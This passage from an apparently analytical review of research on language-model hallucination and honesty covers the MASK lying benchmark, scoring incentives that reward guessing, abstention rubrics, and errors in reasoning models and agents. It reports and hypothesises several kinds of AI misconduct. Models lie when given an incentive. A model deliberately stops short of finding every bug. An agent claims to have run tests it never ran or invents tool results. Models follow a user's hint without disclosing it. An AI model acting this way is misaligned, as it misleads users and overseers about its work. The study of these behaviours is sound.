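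Two interventions suggest that models can become more honest without gaining new knowledge. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama 2 7B and 8.8% for the 13B version. Training the models' activations to resemble those produced by honest prompts raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Neither intervention gave the models the relevant facts, and the models still lied sometimes after each one.

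### Whether the elicited answers are beliefs

MASK's conclusions depend on treating a model's neutral answers as its beliefs. Ren's team defends this by arguing that models use the same fact in different contexts. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which fits the idea that their beliefs are more stable.

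One objection is that a neutral prompt also assigns the model a role. The belief questions come with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, while the pressure prompt may ask the model to write as somebody's publicist. A human ghostwriter who drafts a misleading press release has done something wrong, but whether they have personally asserted its contents is debatable. MASK writes the intent to mislead into its scenarios and does not test whether the model has that intent. Its high lying rates may therefore partly measure willingness to write falsehoods for other people, which is still worth knowing.

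The team tried to validate the method by asking GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its earlier statement was true. Excluding evasive answers, its reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is reassuring about the labels, but it isn't independent evidence of belief because it compares one answer given without pressure with another.

Consistent answers may also reflect training data more than any belief the model holds. Li and colleagues raise this concern about asking models how confident they are, since models may copy the way people express confidence. Examining a model's internal activations doesn't yet resolve the question. The same survey reports that a probe trained on activations separated true from false statements with 71–83% accuracy, but that probes often generalise poorly to new kinds of data.

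Evans and colleagues suggested that a good account of an AI's beliefs should predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations that cause that behaviour. MASK offers some evidence of the first and doesn't address the second. This evidence seems enough to show that a model can give one answer when asked plainly and the opposite when it has an incentive. Whether this counts as lying depends partly on how the word is defined.

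The results are also subject to measurement error. In a sample of 150 examples, the automatic labels matched final labels based on human judgements 86.4% of the time, so a gap of one or two points between models means little. The gap between Grok 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far too large to dismiss as measurement error.

### Misleading work without a false sentence

MASK measures only false statements and deliberately excludes omissions. But a model can mislead someone without stating anything false. Suppose a user asks it to find the errors in a long program. The model could find ten, but it stops after six and describes those six accurately.

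A claim checker such as FActScore would find nothing wrong, because every sentence in the report is true. Someone would have to compare the report with the model's work on similar programs to suspect that it had held back. If the model falsely claimed that a technical fault had stopped it, a checker would need the records of the task to discover this, because Wikipedia wouldn't cover it.

Suppose a model is summarising a set of files, finds that one is missing, and doesn't mention this in its summary. A user might reasonably assume that the model had used the file. It is less clear whether this is dishonest, because the model may not have registered that the omission mattered.

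The strict definition of honesty doesn't cover these cases either, since it restricts only what a system asserts. Evans and colleagues note that a system that makes no statements satisfies it trivially. They use "broad truthfulness" for a wider set of standards, which includes being informative and not misleading people with true statements. They chose the narrower standard because it is easier to specify and enforce, though it allows a system to stay silent about a missing file.

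### Whether hallucination surveys needed to cover honesty

The surveys never set out to cover deception, which is a good defence. Ji's team was writing about systems for tasks such as translation and summarisation, where the obvious question was whether the output matched the source. A patient given the wrong dose is in equal danger whether or not the model believed it was right. Checking facts is also easier than establishing what a model believes, which is one reason Evans's team preferred truthfulness as a standard. Even Ren and colleagues distinguish lies from hallucinations, so a survey of hallucination can reasonably leave out lying.

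This defense fully covers Ji and colleagues. It works less well for the other two teams, because both include sycophancy, and Huang's team describes models that give an answer despite being aware that it is wrong. A survey that includes such cases needs a way to distinguish them from gaps in knowledge, because retrieval can supply a missing fact but may not help a model that already has it. Asking the question again without the user's opinion would often be enough to tell them apart.

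The defence doesn't cover the statement by Zhang and colleagues that honesty just means fewer hallucinations, because that is a claim about honesty. The MASK results are evidence against it. A developer who accepted it could train a larger model, measure fewer factual errors and report an improvement in honesty, even though the model might be just as likely as before to contradict what it knows.

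## The explanation from scoring incentives and the causes surveys had listed

The 2023 surveys discuss at length why a model lacks the right answer, but they give less attention to why it guesses instead of answering "I don't know". In 2025 four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, argued that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing.

### The causes in the earlier surveys

The surveys by Huang's and Zhang's teams find causes of hallucination at each stage of a model's development and use, including flawed training data, the effects of fine-tuning and human feedback, and the random choice of words when generating text.

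HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, condenses the causes given by Ji's, Huang's and Zhang's teams into three: missing knowledge, contradictory or noisy text, and modelling errors. Modelling errors include limits of the attention mechanism and the loss of abilities during training on human feedback. None of the three causes concerns how benchmarks score answers.

### From writing statements to judging them

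Kalai, Nachum and colleagues begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) with pre-training, and prove that it produces errors even if the training text contains none. They call a plausible falsehood a hallucination, but the proof works for any fixed division of statements into valid ones and errors. They revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

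The proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

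err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_class is its error rate on the test. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training distribution gives them. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, which concerns how the model spreads probability over texts, not how confident its wording is.

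The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test:

- The model accepts a false statement. The test presents any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes this one with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often.
- The model rejects a true statement. It gives each such statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all of them together get at most |V|/|E|. A calibrated model must still give rejected statements about as much total probability as the training text does, so the remainder goes to errors.

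Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better by rescaling its probabilities. So if a model misjudges 10% of the test statements, and there are far more possible errors than valid statements, it will write errors at least about 20% of the time.

Some errors occur because the model is too simple for the pattern, and others because there is no pattern to learn. A trigram model makes errors of the first kind. It picks each word from the two before it, so after "completely out of" its choice between "her mind" and "his mind" cannot depend on whether the prompt began with "She" or "He". If half the prompts begin with each, it must be wrong at least half the time.

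### Birthdays and facts seen once

A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model that never saw the date can only guess. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once estimates how often the model will be asked about a fact it has never seen. The facts seen once are used only for this estimate, and the model may well get them right.

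Let s be that share and N the number of training examples. If each answer is random and independent of the others, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays it is 364. Both versions of the paper give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is an approximation for very large N. With δ at zero, the formula gives 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million.

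The bound fits the fact that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since training text repeats them many times. It fits less well with references to books and articles, which models are known for inventing even though other texts usually mention a publication more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent such facts poorly. This may be right, but the same explanation could account for an error about any common fact, so the theory predicts little here.

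The surveys had already attributed many errors to rare facts, and the bound makes that explanation quantitative. But the bound applies to facts that a model never saw, so it does not cover the stored facts that even strong models often fail to recall.

### Why guessing pays

The bound applies to a calibrated model just after pre-training, and later training could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring discourages this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so it never does worse than abstaining. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, raises the expected score.

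Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. A guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L/(1 + L).

If answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t, the penalty for a wrong answer is L = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, 3 points give 75%, and 9 points give 90%.

The penalty can change which model looks better. On the short questions in HalluLens, GPT-4o answered 52.6% correctly and 43.3% wrongly, while Llama 3.1 405B answered 31.6% correctly and 11.6% wrongly. The two tie when the extra correct answers are worth exactly as much as the extra wrong ones cost:

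L = (52.6 − 31.6) / (43.3 − 11.6) ≈ 0.66.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence needed | GPT-4o, points per 100 questions | Llama 3.1 405B, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 52.6 | 31.6 |
| 0.66 | 40% | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 9.3 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 75% | −77.3 | −3.2 |

With a penalty of 3, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. But HalluLens didn't impose these penalties, and either model might have answered differently if told about one.

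To see how common the incentive is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

The link from these scores to models' behaviour is the least certain part of the argument. The mathematics proves that guessing maximises accuracy, but not that chatbots guess because developers pursue accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. It also gives an example of a developer resisting the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. The newer model was right on 22% of all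 questions and wrong on 26%, while o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%.

### Open rubrics

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. The *Nature* paper proposes stating the scoring rule in the question, which it calls an open rubric. In its main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such rules to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence next to many accuracy tests.

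An open rubric can also require guesses. In their tests without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.6%. With an instruction never to abstain, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower without the rule only because it declined so many questions.

The paper also tests whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. These are average scores on SimpleQA, without and then with the method:

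| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

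The method lowers ordinary accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason to reject it. When the scoring includes a penalty, the method raises every score, whether or not the question states the rule. The case for stating the rule therefore depends mostly on the second column. There the instruction forbids abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agree. The small gains in that column come from a second attempt rather than from abstention, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

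Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Their scheme also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess Urraca".

### Whether models follow the stated rule

An open rubric works as intended only if models respond to the number in it. The four models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they still answered far too often. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, report that several leading models almost never abstained even under extreme penalties.

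Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold.

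Without the line, models made some decisions that no fixed level of confidence could explain, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. One version of a model made inconsistent decisions of this kind on up to 40% of the questions. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so poor knowledge of their own confidence can't be the whole problem.

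These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, if a test reports only how often a model abstains, readers could mistake sensitivity to wording for good judgement.

### AA-Omniscience

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark around a penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, credit Kalai's team for the diagnosis. They ask 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software, without giving the model documents or search tools. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, but doesn't give a numerical threshold. With c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a unanswered questions, the score is

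100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so a model raises its expected score by answering only when its confidence is above 50%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, both at 39%, but lost too many points for wrong answers to take the lead.

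Scores have since risen sharply. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy. The company's "hallucination rate" needs careful reading because it divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. The next table compares this rate with more usual measures, using rounded scores and ignoring partly correct answers among the attempts. The middle row comes from the *AA-Omniscience* page before the questions changed.

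| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1 questions) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |

The newest model gives far fewer wrong answers than the oldest. But when it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. It seems to have improved mainly by knowing more, not by abstaining more readily, though the questions it still misses may be the most misleading ones. Other models abstain much more readily. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a rate of 4% on the company's measure.

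That measure is a poor guide by itself, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that declines nearly everything would do very well on it but score close to zero on the benchmark's main scale.

Artificial Analysis has also come closer than most to following the proposal to change the main leaderboards. Version 4.0 of its general Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro and added AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in version 5.0.1. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that older tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K still give no credit for abstaining, and that GSM8K also serves as a training signal.

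### Training that rewards abstention

Developers can also build the incentive into training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training, but afterward it abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA and 27.5% from GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

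This reward looks risky under the threshold formula because an abstention earns as much as a correct answer. That makes t equal to 1, so a model that only maximised reward would decline every question it wasn't certain about. The model presumably kept answering because the training also discourages large changes in behaviour.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. Training a model to follow any threshold a user states is harder. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with thresholds in the prompt, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training.

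### Whether hallucination is inevitable

If better incentives can reduce hallucination, it is natural to ask whether they could eliminate it. Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, cite their work and set out a proof of this kind:

1. List all the models in a computable collection as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
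2. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define a "truth" function f whose answer to sᵢ always differs from the answer that model hᵢ gives.

Every model in the list is then wrong about at least one input. The proof is valid for any architecture and any amount of training, but it assumes that the truth can be any computable function, including one designed to contradict the models. Real facts, such as the name of Afonso II's mother, Dulce, don't depend on what a model says. The proof also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on questions that people ask.

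Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their proof contains a small error. It assigns the k-th input to model number k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so each model gets only one input. Assigning infinitely many inputs to each model would fix the proof.

Their argument from the halting problem uses a less artificial truth. No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a model were wrong about only finitely many cases, adding a table of corrections would give a program that decides every case correctly, which is impossible. A model that answers yes or no to all such questions must therefore be wrong infinitely often.

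Neither argument rules out a model that avoids hallucinating by abstaining, as long as abstaining doesn't count as an error. In the first proof, "I don't know" counts as an output that differs from f, and in the second the model can answer only yes or no. Kalai and colleagues describe a counterexample, a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, although it would be useless for most questions people ask. The proofs are better read as showing that no model can answer everything correctly.

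The birthday bound allows a similar exception. A model can avoid all errors, but only with a large δ, which means it can't closely match the distribution of its training text. The preprint therefore claims that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further.

### The objection from architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, only extends patterns in text. They say it must always produce more words and has no internal representation of what it knows, so rewarding abstention can't teach it when to abstain. In their view, only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. Their own system, the Licensing Oracle, checks claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail.

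Both sides accept that a model can produce the words "I don't know" as easily as any others. They disagree over whether it can tell when to use them, and the evidence suggests that it can. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and was right on 24% of the total. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 48%. If it had the same knowledge as o4-mini and chose which questions to answer at random, it would have been right on about 12% of the total, but it was right on 22%. The two models may differ in knowledge, but detectors that use a model's activations also separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance in many tests.

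The oracle's success doesn't show what causes hallucinations either, because a system that already has the relevant facts can block false claims about them regardless of what caused those claims.

The *Nature* version does not cite this rebuttal, but the preprint had already addressed part of it. The preprint's bounds don't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time, and it accepts that an architecture can cause further errors. The two sides also agree more than the rebuttal suggests. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that models invent details where the training text is sparse, which is close to what the birthday bound predicts.

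### What the surveys had already covered

The surveys already contained most of the incentive explanation. Huang and colleagues blamed fine-tuning that never lets a model decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues reported John Schulman's reward scheme, which penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Kalai's preprint describes such penalties as already well studied, citing the survey by Ji and colleagues. In 2024, Wei and colleagues also suggested penalising wrong answers on SimpleQA.

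The surveys had missed that the field's own accuracy tests could undo the remedies they reviewed. A developer who trained a model to abstain, as the surveys recommended, could then see it fall in the rankings. The omission is understandable, because surveys of hallucination mostly review hallucination benchmarks, and the problem lies largely in general ones. But Zhang's team classed "I don't know" as a defect, which is the same mistake built into accuracy tests.

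Later reviews have taken up the idea unevenly. Mohsin and colleagues, writing two months after the preprint, list "evaluation misalignment" as one of four sources of hallucination, along with theoretical limits, faulty data and the trade-off with creativity. They still conclude that hallucination is intrinsic to language models, although people can change a scoring rule. The 2026 survey by Lamba and colleagues divides causes among data, training and use. Leaderboards don't fit neatly into any of these categories, because much of their influence comes when developers choose which model to release.

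## How the surveys fit reasoning models and agents

The surveys of 2023 mostly describe a model that reads a prompt and answers immediately. Leading models are now usually reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In an agent, software runs the model in a loop. The model plans, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code runner, reads the result and plans again. The user never sees much of this text, so it can contain errors that nobody would find by reading the final answer.

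### Four errors for the old categories

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 312 papers and company reports on reasoning errors. In one of its examples, a model has to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The model gives the remainder for 1024 as 29 instead of 1 and gets three more remainders wrong. It then multiplies the wrong numbers and answers 27 instead of 3.

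Reasoning models and agents make at least four errors that the older surveys hardly discuss:

- A false step behind a correct answer: two slips in a calculation cancel out, and the model gives the right remainder.
- A false report of an action: a coding agent writes that it ran the tests and they passed, but it never ran them.
- An invented tool result: a search fails, and the agent quotes a figure from it anyway.
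- A carried error: the model builds later steps on an earlier mistake, as it did with the 29.

| Error | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False step behind a correct answer | Logical inconsistency or factual contradiction | Fact-conflicting or context-conflicting | Good, if the steps count as output |
| False report of an action | Factual contradiction | Fact-conflicting | Loose |
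| Invented tool result | Context inconsistency, if tool results count as context | Input-conflicting, if tool results count as input | Partial |
| Carried error | No category of its own | No category of its own; "snowballing" is a cause | Poor |

The surveys fit false reasoning steps well as long as the evaluator can see the steps. Some developers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. An evaluator could then still recalculate the remainder and reject the answer 27, but could not find the step that went wrong.

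A report of an action is a claim about the world, so the factual categories technically cover it. But both teams had in mind facts that someone could look up, and only the log of the run shows whether the tests ran. The unified definition by Liu, Gangal and colleagues handles this better, because an evaluator can name the log as the reference world. The log also settles the case of the invented tool result, where the old categories need a result for the answer to conflict with. (Whether a false report is also dishonest depends on what the model believed.)

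Errors carried forward from earlier steps fit the two schemes worst, because both schemes label each statement separately. If a model correctly calculates a product from wrong remainders, the product is consistent with the preceding steps but still false. Both the product and the original mistake would count as fact-conflicting under Zhang's scheme, so a developer couldn't tell from the label which step to repair.

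Research on reasoning models also gave "faithfulness" another meaning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that Huang's team uses the word for agreement with the user's input and for self-consistency, while researchers who study reasoning use it for whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. In one experiment the survey describes, the user mentions thinking that the answer is A, and models often switch to A without mentioning the user's remark in their explanation. That explanation can be faithful in Huang's sense but unfaithful in the newer one, and Wang's team reports that many researchers confuse the two.

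### PersonQA

The debate over whether reasoning models hallucinate more took off on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. PersonQA, one of the tests in it, asks questions about people that public facts can answer. The first two columns of figures come from OpenAI, and the others follow from them:

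| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Neither (calculated) | Wrong, of attempted questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The card describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. But the two published rates for each model don't add up to 100%, as they would if both were shares of attempted answers. The calculation is therefore based on the assumption that both rates are shares of all questions and that the model declined the rest.

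On that reading, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but its error rate among attempted questions rose by less than half. OpenAI attributes the increase to o3 making more claims overall, and so more correct claims as well as more false ones. This accounts for much of the difference. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. o1 therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.7 of the credit for a right one.

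The figures are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because all three models are reasoning models. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. The gap between o1 and o3 was also much smaller on SimpleQA than on PersonQA, with o1 wrong on 44% of all SimpleQA questions and o3 on 51%. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result justified dozens of headlines and added that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test.

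### Whether reasoning training raises hallucination

A better test compares each reasoning model with the model it came from. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, did this for 12 pairs, which they sorted by training method. Some developers fine-tune a model on long worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics. Others use only the reinforcement learning, or only "distillation", which is fine-tuning on the reasoning of a stronger model. The team asked every model questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, without supplying documents. These are six of the pairs:

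| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA, correct | TriviaQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
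| Distillation only | Llama 3.1 8B → DeepSeek's distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Distillation only | Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek's distilled version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models that went through both training stages improved on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The three models trained with only reinforcement learning got worse in five of six comparisons. All five distilled models had a lower average over the two tests, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

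Yao and colleagues interpret lower accuracy as more hallucination, but accuracy also falls when a model declines to answer or never finishes, and neither gives the user false information. Their own analysis suggests that some models never finished. Models with only one stage of training tended to get stuck in loops, trying the same flawed idea in different words. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also gave final answers that didn't match their reasoning.

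The pairs also differ in more than the training method, since the developers used different data and rewards. The Qwen3-32B pair is the cleanest comparison because both rows use the same model, but this means it tests the effect of reasoning before answering, not of the training.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) is more negative, reporting that models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or on long worked solutions did much worse on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA. The HaluEval "hallucination rate" needs careful reading because it measures failures to detect hallucinations in other text. The researchers examined 200 HaluEval cases by hand and traced most errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They suspect that the usual reward is the cause, because it depends only on the final answer and so a model can be rewarded for a lucky result. Their remedy adds a reward for each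 factually correct step.

Surveys have described this evidence as more uniform than it is. Wang and colleagues cite both studies as "consistently finding that reasoning models exhibit higher rates of hallucination", but report in the next paragraph that Yao's team found improvements after both stages of training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports the mixed result, but concludes that growing evidence suggests reasoning models hallucinate more.

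Yu and colleagues set a stricter test. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability that a treatment causes and ΔF the change in factual reliability. The treatment has the suspected side effect if

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F,

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes worth caring about, chosen in advance. Everything else has to stay the same, including the starting model, the test questions and the evaluator. They checked 58 sources, and none met the standard, even when they dropped the requirements for thresholds and margins of error. Yao's study fails because data, rewards and optimisation change together and because it has no separate measure of reasoning ability.

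This leaves the trade-off unproven, though it may still exist. Researchers could settle the question by training several copies of one model, each with a different reward assigned at random, and measuring reasoning, false answers and abstentions on the same questions.

Studies of longer reasoning within a single model have found mixed results. According to Yu's survey, extra reasoning helped one model recall more facts, but chains that contained a wrong fact led to correct answers less often. Calderon's team also found the improvement in recall. In another study, accuracy and hallucination rose and fell irregularly as models got more time, partly because the models became more or less willing to answer. Training also seems to affect willingness to answer. Wang's team describes a study by Song and colleagues in which rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" to unanswerable questions reduced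 false answers and preserved performance on solvable ones.

### Current models and search tools

Reasoning models have since become much more accurate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. On ECLeKTic, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it answered 12.1% of questions wrongly across 12 languages. On AA-Omniscience, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, abstained much more readily.

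OpenAI's internal tests are still hard to interpret. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an internal hallucination benchmark, but the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in Fortune (2026), pointed out that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. OpenAI's launch post also gives each score as the maximum at any effort setting, and users may not get the setting that produced it.

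Most of these tests ask a model to answer from memory, while many chatbots search the web. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025, covers ordinary user requests with search switched on. It also gives the number of correct claims per response, from which one can estimate the number of incorrect ones:

| Model | Incorrect, of all claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response (calculated) |
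|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The reasoning model o3 and the ordinary model GPT-4o had almost the same error rate per claim. Responses from o3 contained slightly more incorrect claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. In the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model made more correct claims than the ordinary one and about half as many incorrect ones. That result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning models hallucinate more.

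These rates are far below o3's on PersonQA, but the difference doesn't measure the benefit of search. The requests were ordinary, whereas benchmark designers choose difficult questions, and the chart has no figures for the same requests without search. Search also adds retrieval and reading errors, which tests of memory such as SimpleQA can't detect.

### What the newer surveys added

*Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model* (August 2025) has the title closest to a survey of reasoning models, but it is mainly an experiment. Liu, Lu and Wei gave six models 50 multiple-choice questions on books from the Chinese school curriculum, such as *Journey to the West* and *Jane Eyre*, and coded the reasoning in all 300 responses by hand. Of the 214 correct answers, 54 (25%) came with reasoning that contained a hallucination, which a benchmark that scores only final answers would have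 missed. These included 22 of the 36 correct answers from OpenAI's o1, but only 5 of the 42 from DeepSeek-R1.

The comparison between models is weaker than the overall finding. OpenAI didn't show users o1's full reasoning, so the coders probably compared DeepSeek's actual steps with an explanation or summary from o1. The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1 to check the human coding, including the coding of its own responses. Its labels differed from the human labels in 102 cases, and the researchers kept their original label in 81 of them.

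Liu and colleagues repeat Ji's definition and Huang's split between factual and faithfulness hallucinations, but their own coding produced four types: misreading, fabrication, logical flaws and formatting errors. The two largest resemble the older intrinsic and extrinsic types from summarisation research. They also propose that misreading leads to fabrication and then to unstable logic, but their evidence is that misreading and fabrication occurred together 33 times, which can't show which came first. They propose two remedies, abstention and correction by a second model. Apart from the DeepSeek check, they rely on other researchers' results for these, though Yu credits them with testing both.

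Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, keep Huang's two types and promote logical inconsistency to a third. (They credit Zhang's three types to Banerjee and colleagues.) Their most relevant addition is "procedural hallucination", in which a model makes only true statements but reaches them by flawed reasoning or without support from its training data. Formally, if D is the set of true statements and X the training data, a response is a procedural hallucination when

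every statement s in the response is in D, and no single x in X implies s.

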